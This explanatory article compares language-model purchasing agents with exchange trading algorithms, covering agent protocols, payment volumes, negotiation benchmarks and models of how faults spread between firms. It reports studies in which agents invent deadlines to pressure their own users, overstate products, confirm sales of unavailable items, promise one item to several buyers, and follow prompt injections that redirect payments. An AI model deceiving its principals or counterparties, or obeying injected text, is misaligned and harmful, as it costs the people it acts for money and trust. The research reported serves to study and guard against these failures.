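# How language-model agents dealing between companies differ from trading algorithms on an exchange

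## The two systems being compared

A trading algorithm is a program that chooses orders and sends them to a trading venue without a person approving each one. Banks and trading firms have run such programs on stock and futures exchanges for decades. Language-model agents are newer. They use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to pursue a goal by reading text, calling software tools and acting on the results. Companies are beginning to let such agents find suppliers, negotiate, order and pay for a principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. Agent commerce is buying, selling and contracting done by agents, either between firms or between firms and consumers.

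Trading algorithms work inside an exchange, which provides much that two firms dealing directly must arrange for themselves or do without. This difference matters because warnings about agent commerce often cite the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within an hour amid automated selling.

### How a trade happens on an exchange

Suppose a pension fund's algorithm places an order to buy 500 shares at no more than $50.03 each. The fund cannot trade directly on the exchange, so the order goes through a broker, a member firm that checks it and passes it on. The order contains little more than the name of the share, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and the price limit.

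The exchange compares the order with its order book, a public list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell are 300 shares at $50.02 and 400 at $50.03. The exchange's computer matches the fund's order with the first 300 and with 200 of the next 400, and the fund owes $25,012. There is no negotiation, and the fund usually never learns who sold. But anyone who follows the exchange's data feed can see at once that the cheapest offer has risen by a cent, and other algorithms may act on that.

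At this point the trade is only a pair of promises. Clearing determines who owes what to whom, and a central counterparty (a clearing house that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer) takes over both promises. Settlement then swaps the shares for cash, normally one business day after the trade in the United States. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the sequence as a chain from quote to order, trade, cleared obligation, settlement and auditable record. According to Gong, a trading algorithm usually belongs to one institution, one venue and one strategy, with brokers, exchanges or clearing members between it and its counterparties. A language-model agent may buy data from one service, analysis from another and execution from a third, so that a single transaction runs through a network of separate parties.

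### How the valve purchase happens

Suppose a manufacturer needs 1,000 valves. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a similar case, in which an inventory agent detects low stock and tells an internal order agent, which places orders with outside suppliers' agents.

The manufacturer's buying agent reads the engineers' request, looks for suppliers and writes to several of them. One supplier's selling agent offers the valves at $43. The buying agent asks for a lower price in return for a firm order, and the two settle on $40 each, or $40,000 in all. The supplier has no castings in stock, so its agent orders them from a foundry's agent, in a second negotiation that the manufacturer never sees. The supplier machines the castings and ships the valves. The manufacturer pays when its agent places the order or, as is common between firms, against an invoice some weeks after delivery.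 Only the two firms know the $40 price. Unless they buy insurance or a bank guarantee, no third party covers the loss if either firm breaks its promise, and the promises take weeks to fulfil instead of a day.

Five published protocols, which are common formats for messages between different companies' software, cover parts of this purchase:

- The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, such as the manufacturer's stock database. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered it as a replacement for custom-building a connection to every data source, and the Model Context Protocol site compares it to a USB-C port.
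- Agent2Agent, or A2A, carries messages and tasks between agents, including agents of different firms.
- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, carries payment mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI, handles checkout, the step at which a chosen basket becomes an order with a merchant.
- x402 handles machine payments. A server answers a request with a price, and the requesting program pays over the same web connection, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer pegs it to a currency such as the dollar).

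These protocols do not form a settled stack. S&P Global (2026), in a report that Visa reprints, lists OpenAI's checkout protocol beside competing and related ones from Google, Stripe and Visa, and calls the field "fragmented". In April, Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two competing standards for machine payments. On 14 July, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to govern x402. The body's 40 members included Stripe, which had built a competing protocol with the firm Tempo. Firms appear to be joining several competing groups at once, so membership is weak evidence of which protocol they will use.

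*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each agent publishes a card at a fixed web address with its skills, its location and the way to log in. The buying agent opens a task with the supplier's agent, and the task then passes through states such as submitted, working, input required, completed or rejected. The protocol assumes that the other agent is opaque, which matters for how faults travel, because the buyer's side cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. While the supplier's agent looks for castings, the manufacturer's agent sees that the task is "working" but gets no information about any foundry. Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 came out only in March 2026.

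AP2 handles the authority to spend. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which now hosts the protocol, describes an open mandate that sets limits, followed by a closed mandate for a specific purchase. For the valves, an open mandate might allow up to 1,000 valves at no more than $42 each before the end of November. If the agent finds a deal at $40, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase, and the merchant's software checks that the deal falls within the limits. If a person is present, they approve the final purchase directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats any agent involved as a potential attacker, so it requires deterministic code, not a language model, to do the checking.

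This limits overspending but protects less well against misunderstanding, because the agent drafts the mandate and the specification does not cover how it turns the engineers' request into that draft. If the agent writes down the wrong pressure rating and the buyer signs without noticing, every later check will pass. The result is a performance failure, in which payment and delivery take place as agreed but the agent agreed to the wrong thing. AP2 also does not cover how one shopping agent delegates a mandate to another. The supplier's agent would buy the castings under separate authority granted by the supplier, and the protocol has no standard way to link that authority to the manufacturer's.

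### How far agent commerce has got

An agent can either recommend suppliers to a person, who then places the order, or execute the purchase by placing the order itself. Agents are still mostly used to recommend. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had "so far mainly used AI agents in recommendation mode", with humans still completing the transaction. She said that trading firms likewise mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. *AP2*, a documentation page from the software vendor Lumar, rated adoption of the mandate protocol as "early pilots" on 28 July 2026.

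The large published figures are for x402, because it settles payments on public blockchains, where anyone can count them. KPMG's *The next era of payments* put the overall figures for February 2026 at 161.32 million transactions worth $43.57 million, with about 417,000 buyers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) confirmed the scale of those totals in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* by counting payments directly from the ledger. They found 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the busiest blockchain for x402, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. A rougher count on a second blockchain, Solana, added 49.5 million payments.

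The usual signs of fake trading do not show what the payments were for, because genuine agents also make small, regular, automatic payments. Ling and colleagues instead traced where the money came from and where it ended up, grouped wallets that shared a source of funds, and checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group.

| What the ledger shows on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
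|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or money circles inside a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: money reaches a wallet outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, nearly all in a November 2025 campaign, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Faking payments costs the payer almost nothing because the intermediary that relays an x402 payment also covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that about $355,583 in fees would reproduce the entire count. They put the independent economy between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the sum that demonstrably reached a service in the protocol's public catalogue. The range is wide because some internal payments could be the bookkeeping of a platform with real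 customers, and some unattributed payments could be fakes that the method missed.

Commercial counts support the same conclusion once their definitions are taken into account. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which Visa commissioned, removed the wash and test activity it could identify and counted $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026. The dollar total is close to the $12.8 million that Ling and colleagues could not attribute, although the periods and blockchains differ. The transaction count is far higher than their 20.5 million, so Visa's filter probably let through many tiny internal payments. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give about 14 cents. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later adjusted total of $19 million and reports that roughly 4,000 wallets accounted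 for about 90% of the spending.

The most recent figure, from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), covers August 2026 and looks like a large increase, but 88% of the sum went through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. Bitquery, a data vendor, counted every payment that used the kind of signed authorisation x402 uses, whether or not a known x402 intermediary relayed it. Ling and colleagues show that this looser definition raises the value on Base alone from $44 million to $772 million. Payments that looked like agents' purchases made up 71% of Bitquery's 18.3 million payments but were worth very little. Bitquery gives their value as about $57,000, in one place for Base and Polygon together and in another for Polygon alone, and 5.7 million one-cent payments on Polygon already add up to that amount. One wallet on Base paid the same address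 13.2 million times in 52 days. Without the two largest payment loops, about 2.2 million agent-like payments a month remained, and the ledger does not record whether a language model initiated any of them.

None of this measures the valve purchase, because x402 mostly carries tiny payments for data and computing, and a $40,000 order that a manufacturer pays for by bank transfer does not appear on a public blockchain. The evidence so far on agents that order goods between firms consists of specifications, pilots and the judgement of people such as Breeden. Claims about how such a system would fail therefore rest mainly on its design and on experiments, and there is very little operating record to check them against.

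### Two accounts of the danger

Breeden treats trading and commerce as separate problems. In trading, she worries that agents could amplify volatility in a market already under stress if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". The Bank of England is working with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also asks whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown.

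Her list for commerce instead covers how users give secure consent (especially to many transactions at once), how disputes get settled, who is liable for an erroneous or fraudulent purchase, and how to avoid walled gardens as AI firms and payment systems each write their own protocols. She does not raise the possibility that many buying agents will react alike, perhaps because her examples are a holiday, a fridge and a wardrobe, where one bad purchase harms one household. The speech does not address the different case of a thousand manufacturers whose buying agents run on the same model.

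In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, extend the worry about trading algorithms to AI agents. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact, and "permeability" for how much events in those markets affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect agents to deal faster than people can react, as high-frequency trading programs already do. Tight connections and rapid feedback between those programs can produce behaviour nobody planned, and their main example is the 2010 crash. They argue that a similar crash in a permeable agent economy that nobody designed could cause widespread financial harm outside it. The valve purchase is almost completely permeable, since it moves ordinary dollars and physical valves.

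They also coin the term high-frequency negotiation. If most people have an assistant that bargains for them, and more bargaining wins better terms, then competition will push assistants to negotiate more and more often. Their first concern is inequality. They cite early studies in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users, and more frequent negotiation would let those users benefit from that advantage more often.

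The speed and connections in this analogy are plausible for agents, but the feedback is less certain. In 2010 the algorithms could all track the same falling prices, and Tomašev and colleagues do not identify what would replace that shared signal among agents that bargain in private. A buying agent could go through forty rounds with forty suppliers in a minute without the next manufacturer's agent learning anything from it. This does not refute the warning, but it leaves the feedback, its central step, unexplained.

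### Coupling and the four tests of danger

Permeability concerns the boundary between the agents' economy and everyone else's. Coupling, a narrower term, is the degree to which a change or fault in one firm's system causes a change or fault in another's. For example, the supplier's agent might misread a drawing, causing the foundry to cast 1,000 valve bodies to the wrong thickness and have to scrap them.

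Suppose that each firm with a fault passes it to *r* further firms on average. If *r* is below 1, the fault dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *r*) firms, counting the first, which is two firms when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the fault may keep spreading until few new firms are left to reach. Real supply chains are less uniform, but this simple model shows why a modest increase in coupling can make a fault spread much further when coupling is already high.

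Coupling is only part of what makes a system dangerous, and four tests of danger cover the rest:

1. How often do faults start? A purchasing agent that misreads one order in 10,000 is a nuisance. One that misreads an order in 50 gives even weak coupling plenty to work with.
2. How many firms do they reach? A fault can travel along a chain of orders, as from supplier to foundry. It can also arrive as a common shock, a single event such as a faulty model update that hits many agents at once without any firm passing it to another.
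3. How much loss can nobody absorb? If the supplier can refund $40,000 from its cash or its insurance, the damage stops there. If the refund bankrupts the supplier, part of the loss falls on the foundry, which is still waiting for payment for its castings.
4. How long does a person have to notice and act? The pension fund's order can fill in well under a second. The valves take weeks to arrive, and an engineer who reads the order confirmation has time to spot a wrong part number. If the buying agent paid in stablecoin when it placed the order, however, the money left within seconds, and the engineer can stop the shipment but not the payment.

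## Fixed order messages and natural-language messages

The pension fund's order for 500 shares and the manufacturer's inquiry about 1,000 valves are both requests to buy. An exchange order is a short list of fields, each of which accepts only certain entries, so a program can check almost everything in the fund's order before the order takes effect.

### What an order can contain

| Field | The fund's order | An entry the exchange rejects |
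|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The share's code | A code the exchange does not list |
| Side | Buy | Blank |
| Quantity | 500 | A number above the maximum order size |
| Price | $50.03 | $50.0317, which is finer than the smallest price step |
| Order type | Limit | "Best you can do" |
| Time in force | Until today's close | A date in the past |

A limit order trades only at its stated price or better, while a market order takes the best price available. Time in force sets how long an unfilled order stays on the book.

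When an order arrives, the exchange's software checks that each required field holds a permitted entry, then compares the quantity and price with the exchange's limits. If a check fails, the software returns a rejection with a code for the reason, and the order never reaches the book, where other traders could see it and react. These checks catch impossible and enormous orders but miss many that are wrong. If the fund meant to order 500 shares and its algorithm submitted an order for 5,000, the order would pass any size limit above 5,000.

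Firms already send each other purchase orders in fixed formats. The MACH Alliance, an association of software companies, describes a prototype in *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026). The report notes that electronic purchase orders and automatic restocking commit company money every day with nobody watching. That works because people negotiated the terms once and wrote them down as rules. Suppose the manufacturer orders its valves this way and someone types 10,000 instead of 1,000. The supplier's system accepts at most 2,000 valves per order, so it rejects the message and a clerk corrects the number.

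### What a message can contain

In a negotiation, the supplier's agent might write: "We can do $40 if you confirm today, built to the drawing you sent in March. We will hold castings for a repeat order in spring. Most plants in your region choose this valve." An exchange order could include the $40 price, but not the condition that the buyer confirm today, the reference to the March drawing, the promise to hold castings, or the sentence about other plants, which is meant to influence the reader.

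If the typing error occurs in this conversation, the buying agent writes that it needs 10,000 valves and asks for a volume discount. The supplier's agent thinks it is dealing with a large customer and offers $36 each. The buying agent was aiming for $40, so it treats the lower price as a success. The two firms have a deal for $360,000, and the supplier's agent orders 10,000 castings from the foundry. Both agents find the quantity plausible, and each message that repeats it gives them more reason to believe it.

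A single sentence of sales talk can offset a higher price. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, added a sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the added sentences looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price premiums that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $40 valve, that would be 64 cents to $8.56. However, the products were headphones and coffee machines, and the reference model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

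Marketplaces for agents can combine fixed fields with free text. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents choose from 31 types of action, such as searching, making an offer or scheduling a shipment. Ten of these accept free text, which the platform stores without interpreting. The platform can therefore tell that an action is an offer, but it cannot check what the seller writes about the item.

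### Ambiguity, invention and prompt injection

Ambiguous wording can lead two agents to record different terms from the same conversation. "Delivered by 30 November" may mean that the valves leave the supplier by that date or reach the manufacturer by then. "The drawing you sent in March" could refer to either drawing if there were two. In Raffles v Wichelhaus, an English case from 1864, a buyer and a seller agreed on the sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on the ship Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December, and each side meant a different one.

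The MACH Alliance prototype has each company keep a signed record of its own half of the negotiation. Comparing the two records would show if one company had recorded $40 and the other $43. The comparison would not have caught the misunderstanding over the Peerless, because both sides would have signed the same ship's name.

Invention occurs when an agent states a term or fact that nobody authorised. In one exchange in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a negotiating agent invented a two-minute time limit and told its own user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected in time. That is a single example, but Wang and colleagues report a rate for their simulated market. Under ordinary instructions, in 15.4% of the sales that the tested agents committed to, both sides confirmed completion although the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition.

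Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, studied made-up claims about real products. They took ten data tools that compete to supply information from Amazon, and ten more for Instagram, and ran every tool on every question in advance to learn which questions each tool could answer. A seller agent for each tool then rewrote its description over many rounds. Each agent had a sample of its tool's output and was told only to get the tool selected more often. The researchers neither encouraged the agents to exaggerate nor asked them to be honest.

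With all five seller models, the agents claimed more and more in their descriptions, including data that the tools mostly failed to return. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash finished with an average of 4.7 claims per Amazon description that their own sample output contradicted, while no other model exceeded 0.8. In the Gemini market, the descriptions became so alike that buying agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resorted to choosing tools by their position in the list. The share of Amazon questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have achieved by picking tools at random. With the other four seller models, buyers kept their success rate.

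The buyers in this experiment saw no vendor names, prices or usage counts, so a real purchasing agent would have more information. The result still points to a difference from exchange orders, in which a share code refers to a security that the exchange has listed and the seller doesn't decide what the code means. The supplier's agent writes its own description of the valve, and if it claims a pressure rating of 40 bar for a valve rated at 25, no field in the message conflicts with the claim.

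Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the other side's words as one body of text and has to tell them apart. Exchange software avoids this problem because it either treats the contents of a price field as a price or rejects them. A digital signature proves who wrote a message but does not make its content safe to act on. MACH Alliance therefore treated suppliers' prose as suspect even when the supplier had valid credentials.

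### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to see how agents buy through conversation. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents answer for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. An agent can search, send text, send an order proposal, pay or collect its messages. Order proposals have fixed fields for items, quantities and prices, while messages and business descriptions are free text. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and gets no value from a purchase unless it includes all of them.

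The researchers ran each experiment five times, on models that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. The agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o reached 100% in some conditions. The mildest case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5, which is well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues describe for replying first.

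Position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash spread their choices almost evenly over three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the list. If the proposals were also equally good, accepting the first to arrive did not leave the customer worse off in this test, but an agent that doesn't wait for the others can't know that. An exchange compares offers for the trader, because its order book ranks them by price before arrival time. An offer at $50.02 is filled before an earlier one at $50.03 if both are on the book when the buyer's order comes in.

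Several 2026 studies test newer models on related tasks, though none of them repeats this experiment:

- Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels. Five models, all small or weak, picked whichever hotel came first in 88% to 100% of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' attributes. This concerns position in a list, where the stronger models of 2025 already did well.
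- An example in *MemoryArena* (2026) shows GPT-5-mini buying the first plausible moisturiser for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked further and paid $13.45.
- Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* pairs one buyer with one seller. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better price in 95% of purchases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently, yet still got a poor price in roughly 90%.
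- *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scores how much of the available price range an agent keeps when it bargains with suppliers. Accepting the opening quote scores 0.50. The 18 models scored between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7), and none reached the supplier's lowest price.

Sonnet 4.5 compared products on a page, but in the 2025 market it in some cases took the first proposal every time. This is probably because a page shows all the alternatives together, while proposals arrive one by one and the agent has to decide to wait. In the newer studies, agents make counteroffers more often, with mixed results on price. These studies do not show whether an agent that has an acceptable offer will wait for a slower supplier. The Microsoft test could not, because it had only one seller, whose opening price was always above the buyer's limit.

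A firm can handle this in code rather than rely on the model. The buying agent in the MACH Alliance prototype negotiates with three suppliers at once for 100 tents, and a rule in its code prevents it from accepting any offer until every supplier has given a final answer. When the developers removed that rule, the fastest supplier won the order whatever its price. With the rule in place, the buyer could compare final offers of $92.24 and $91.68 and take the cheaper one.

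Fixed fields alone would not remove the influence of the agent that makes the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studies agents that post bids and offers against a standing quote. The first offer pulled later ones towards it, even from agents on the opposite side who were free to start elsewhere.

Bansal and colleagues also tested manipulation by sellers, comparing an honest business description with five manipulative ones. These used false credentials, invented popularity, scares about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger form of prompt injection. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator. The manipulative text was all in the free-form descriptions, and the fixed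 fields of the order proposals gave no protection because the agent had already chosen a seller.

Tang and colleagues found a different kind of failure in 2026. Their buying agents ran on much newer models than any in the 2025 market, but ordinary, specific, false descriptions still misled them, without any prompt injection or scare story. A model can learn to distrust alarming or manipulative wording, but it can't tell from the wording alone that a pressure rating is false.

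### What conversation can repair

An exchange can only accept or reject an order. Suppose the manufacturer is opening a second plant and really needs 10,000 valves. A limit of 2,000 blocks that order just as it blocks the typing error, and the order form has no field for an explanation. In a conversation, the buying agent can mention the new plant before anyone asks, and the supplier's agent can point out that the last three orders were for 1,000 and ask whether the number is right.

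Agents can also learn facts through conversation that no listing contains. In one version of their market, Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, but the assistant had to ask about prices and extras. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement, so the conversations must have helped them find good prices as well as suitable sellers.

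Natural-language messages can help an agent negotiate, but they can also reveal its user's limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested both effects with scripted agents. An agent that shared harmless evidence, questioned supposedly final offers and asked its user before accepting succeeded in 92% of scenarios. Agents that conceded in fixed steps, and never shared evidence or challenged an offer, succeeded in 13% to 15%. The 92% is an upper bound, because the successful agent was written with knowledge of how the scenarios were generated. When that agent's messages included one more sentence, stating the most its user would accept, every agreement landed exactly on that limit and the user gained nothing from the bargaining.

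Keeping such a number out of an agent's prose is hard. The MACH Alliance developers wrote an automatic test that searched outgoing messages for private figures, and they caught a figure written once as "9.168k" and another time in an unusual character set.

The supplier's agent has little reason to question a sale ten times the usual size, so it is uncertain whether it would query the 10,000 valves. If it does ask, the buying agent may see the same number in every earlier message and confirm it, or invent a reason for it. Asking corrects the mistake only if the buying agent then checks something outside the conversation, such as the engineers' request or the stock records.

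### Mandates and typed contracts

Agents could bargain in free text and then enter the result in fixed fields for a program to check. AP2's payment mandates work this way. If the manufacturer's mandate set a limit of 1,000 valves, the supplier's software would reject a final purchase of 10,000. The mandate works like an exchange's size limit but can be much tighter, because the buyer sets it for a single purchase. The checks would not catch an extra zero in the mandate itself, or a wrong pressure rating.

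*AGTP-Commerce* (Hood, 2026), one author's draft and not a standard, proposes a typed record of the whole agreement. The seller's agent fills in the price, the payment route and timing, and the dispute deadline, and both agents sign. The record describes the work only by reference to the buyer's original request. For the valves, the $40,000 would be in a field that any program can check, while the pressure rating, the choice of drawing and the meaning of "delivered" would stay wherever they were in the request.

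Hood's default dispute period is seven days, and in the draft's sample record it ends a week after the agents commit. That may suit a booking or a data query, but a manufacturer that accepted the default would lose its right to dispute the valves weeks before they arrived. The draft also has the buyer's agent tell the seller the maximum it may spend, so that the seller can check that the budget covers the price. This does little harm when the price comes from a published list, as it usually does in Hood's scheme, but in a negotiation it would reveal the buyer's limit, which the MACH Alliance developers worked to hide.

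Firms could put more of the deal into fixed fields, starting with the part number, the drawing's version and the pressure rating. Some ambiguities would then become mismatches that a program can detect. But both firms have to agree in advance on what each field means, and the more they settle beforehand, the more the purchase resembles the old electronic order with its fixed terms. They would still need free text for whatever they did not foresee, such as a substitute alloy, a partial shipment or the remedy if one valve in fifty leaks.

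A typed message also needs a record to check it against. In the market that Wang and colleagues built, a seller accepts an offer through a fixed action with no free text, but the platform does not then reserve the item. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.5, tried to promise one item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, and each did so more often under sales targets and deadlines. An exchange keeps the order book itself, so it can remove an offer to sell 300 shares once a buyer has taken it and prevent a second buyer from taking it too. But the supplier keeps the record of how many valves are still unsold, and the manufacturer's agent has to rely on what the supplier says is in it.

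## What an agent can do beyond the transaction

An exchange can keep one reliable record of every offer partly because a trading algorithm can only send, change or cancel an order. Those three actions make up its action space, the set of things a system is able to do. If the pension fund's algorithm buys 5,000 shares instead of 500, the fund can sell the 4,500 it did not want. If the price has dropped 50 cents in the meantime, the mistake costs $2,250 plus fees, and nothing else needs correcting. A large enough mistake can also move prices for everyone else, as in 2010, but the direct harm to the fund is a bad position, which has a dollar value at any moment.

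A language-model agent can do whatever its tools allow. The manufacturer might let its buying agent pay invoices, send drawings, write code to convert a supplier's data, change the production schedule, sign terms and hire another agent to arrange freight. Text planted by an attacker may cause a chatbot to give a misleading answer. In an agent with tools, the same text can lead to leaked data or an irreversible action, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The survey cites a flaw, since patched, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a specially written email could expose a company's data without a user clicking anything.

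### One wrong pressure rating

Harm can also spread through an agent's tools without an attacker. Suppose the manufacturer builds the valves into pumps, and its engineers ask for valves rated at 40 bar. Their request also mentions a test at 25 bar, and the buying agent mistakenly orders valves rated at 25 bar.

| Step | What happens | Who could see the error |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The buying agent orders 1,000 valves rated at 25 bar | The manufacturer's engineers, if they compare the order with their request |
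| Castings | The supplier's agent orders thinner castings from the foundry | Nobody at either firm, because a 25-bar valve is an ordinary product |
| Production schedule | The buying agent books pump assembly for the week the valves arrive | A planner, but only by opening the order, since the schedule lists just a part number, a quantity and a date |
| Delivery | The warehouse compares the valves with the order, and they match | An inspector who compares the marking on a valve with the engineers' request |
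| Safety record | The buying agent fills in the pump's safety file and copies the rating from the engineers' request, so the file lists 40 bar | Someone who compares the file with the valve itself or the supplier's certificate |
| Customer notice | The buying agent emails customers that 40-bar pumps will ship on 12 January | No customer, unless one opens a pump and reads the marking |

The error is hardest to find after the fifth step, because the safety file then contains the number the engineers expect. The order and the file contradict each other, but each looks right on its own, and no one in the table has a routine reason to read both. Each agent also acted within its permissions, and both suppliers delivered what the buyer ordered. In the pension fund's case, by contrast, the fund, its broker and the exchange all have the same wrong figure of 5,000.

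A refund would not undo all of this. The manufacturer might recover some of the $40,000 it paid by reselling the valves, but it would still have to stop assembly, correct the safety file and write to its customers. If any pumps were already running at 40 bar, someone could get hurt before the warning arrived.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, build their measure of risk around this difficulty. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They measure each kind of harm separately and never offset one against another, because no fixed rate converts a privacy breach into a financial loss. They also distinguish reversible from irreversible harm. A software team can roll back an update that caused an outage, but it may be unable to recover a deleted database. A hospital can override an AI assistant's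 bad recommendation until somebody acts on it. A payment agent can make a transfer that no bank will return.

### Two routes from one agent to another

The wrong rating stayed within one chain of orders. Whether a fault spreads more widely depends on *r*, the average number of other firms that each faulty firm passes it to. Nagaraj and Lee call this the branching ratio, apply it to agents, and divide it between two routes by which a fault can spread.

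A fault in one agent can reach another directly if they share login credentials, a tool or a database. An agent can also persuade another to act, even one whose software has no fault, by sending a message that makes a request look authorised. The receiving agent then carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions. For example, a compromised agent at a supplier might tell customers' agents that a revised standard now permits 25-bar valves in 40-bar systems. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but a plausible false statement can be enough.

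The branching ratio for each route is the average number of links an agent has multiplied by the chance that the fault crosses each link. Suppose each agent shares systems with seven others and the fault crosses 10% of those links. The technical ratio is then 0.7. If each agent can also message ten others, and 5% of them accept the false request, the persuasion ratio is 0.5. With either route alone, the ratio is below 1 and the fault dies out. But if a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes, the ratios add to 1.2 and the fault can keep spreading.

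For a combined ratio *r* above 1, the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches, *S*, solves

*S* = 1 − e^(−*rS*).

The last term is the chance that an agent escapes because none of its links passes it the fault. At *r* = 1.2 the solution is about 0.31, so a large outbreak reaches about 31% of all agents. The same number is the chance that a fault starting in one random agent grows into a large outbreak. Roughly two in three starting faults therefore die out early, so a long run of harmless incidents would not prove that the ratio is below 1.

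| Technical ratio | Persuasion ratio | How a persuaded agent passes the fault on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | Does not apply | Dies out after 3.3 agents on average |
| 0 | 0.5 | By persuasion | Dies out after 2 agents on average |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | By persuasion only | Dies out after 6.7 agents on average, if the first fault is technical |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | By both routes | Can reach 31% of all agents |
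| 0.8 | 0.8 | By both routes | Can reach 64% of all agents |

The third row shows another case that Nagaraj and Lee consider, in which persuaded agents can pass on only the false message. The fault can then spread indefinitely only if the larger of the two ratios exceeds 1. With ratios of 0.7 and 0.5 it cannot, but persuasion still doubles the average damage, from 3.3 agents to 6.7.

All of these ratios are invented. Nagaraj and Lee chose their own values (0.8 and 0.4 for the case that adds up to 1.2) to illustrate the model, and they describe measuring real ones as the main unsolved problem. Several assumptions also matter to the result:

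- **Persuaded agents spread the fault by both routes.** The ratios add only if this is true. Nagaraj and Lee think it usually is when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read.
- **Links are random, and any two agents are equally likely to have one.** Trade between firms has hubs, such as a distributor that sells to hundreds of manufacturers. Nagaraj and Lee expect a threshold to exist in other networks too, but at a different value.
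- **The technical links are independent of the message links.** In practice, agents that share tools are often the ones that talk to each other. The overlap lowers the combined ratio, while hubs that have many links of both kinds raise it. The paper leaves open which effect is larger.
- **Each link passes the fault on with a fixed chance.** The model has no clock, so nobody notices the fault halfway through and warns the others.

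The first assumption is less convincing between companies than inside one. The manufacturer and the supplier exchange messages but usually do not write to the same database, so a supplier's agent that accepts a false claim may be able to pass on only the claim itself. That would put much of today's trade between firms closer to the third row than the fourth. A shared parts catalogue would change this, because an agent that accepted the false rating could enter it in the catalogue, where every other buyer's agent would read it.

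The fault must also be able to spread. The wrong rating in the valve order affects only that order. A false claim about a safety standard concerns every buyer of valves, so it could spread much further.

Some evidence suggests that the persuasion ratio could be high. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) used published success rates for prompt injection to calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if all of them ran on the most resistant leading model in the benchmark they used. With ten readers, the ratio passes 1 once more than one reader in ten accepts the message. However, those success rates describe deliberate attacks, and an honest mistake in a supplier's message may well be less persuasive.

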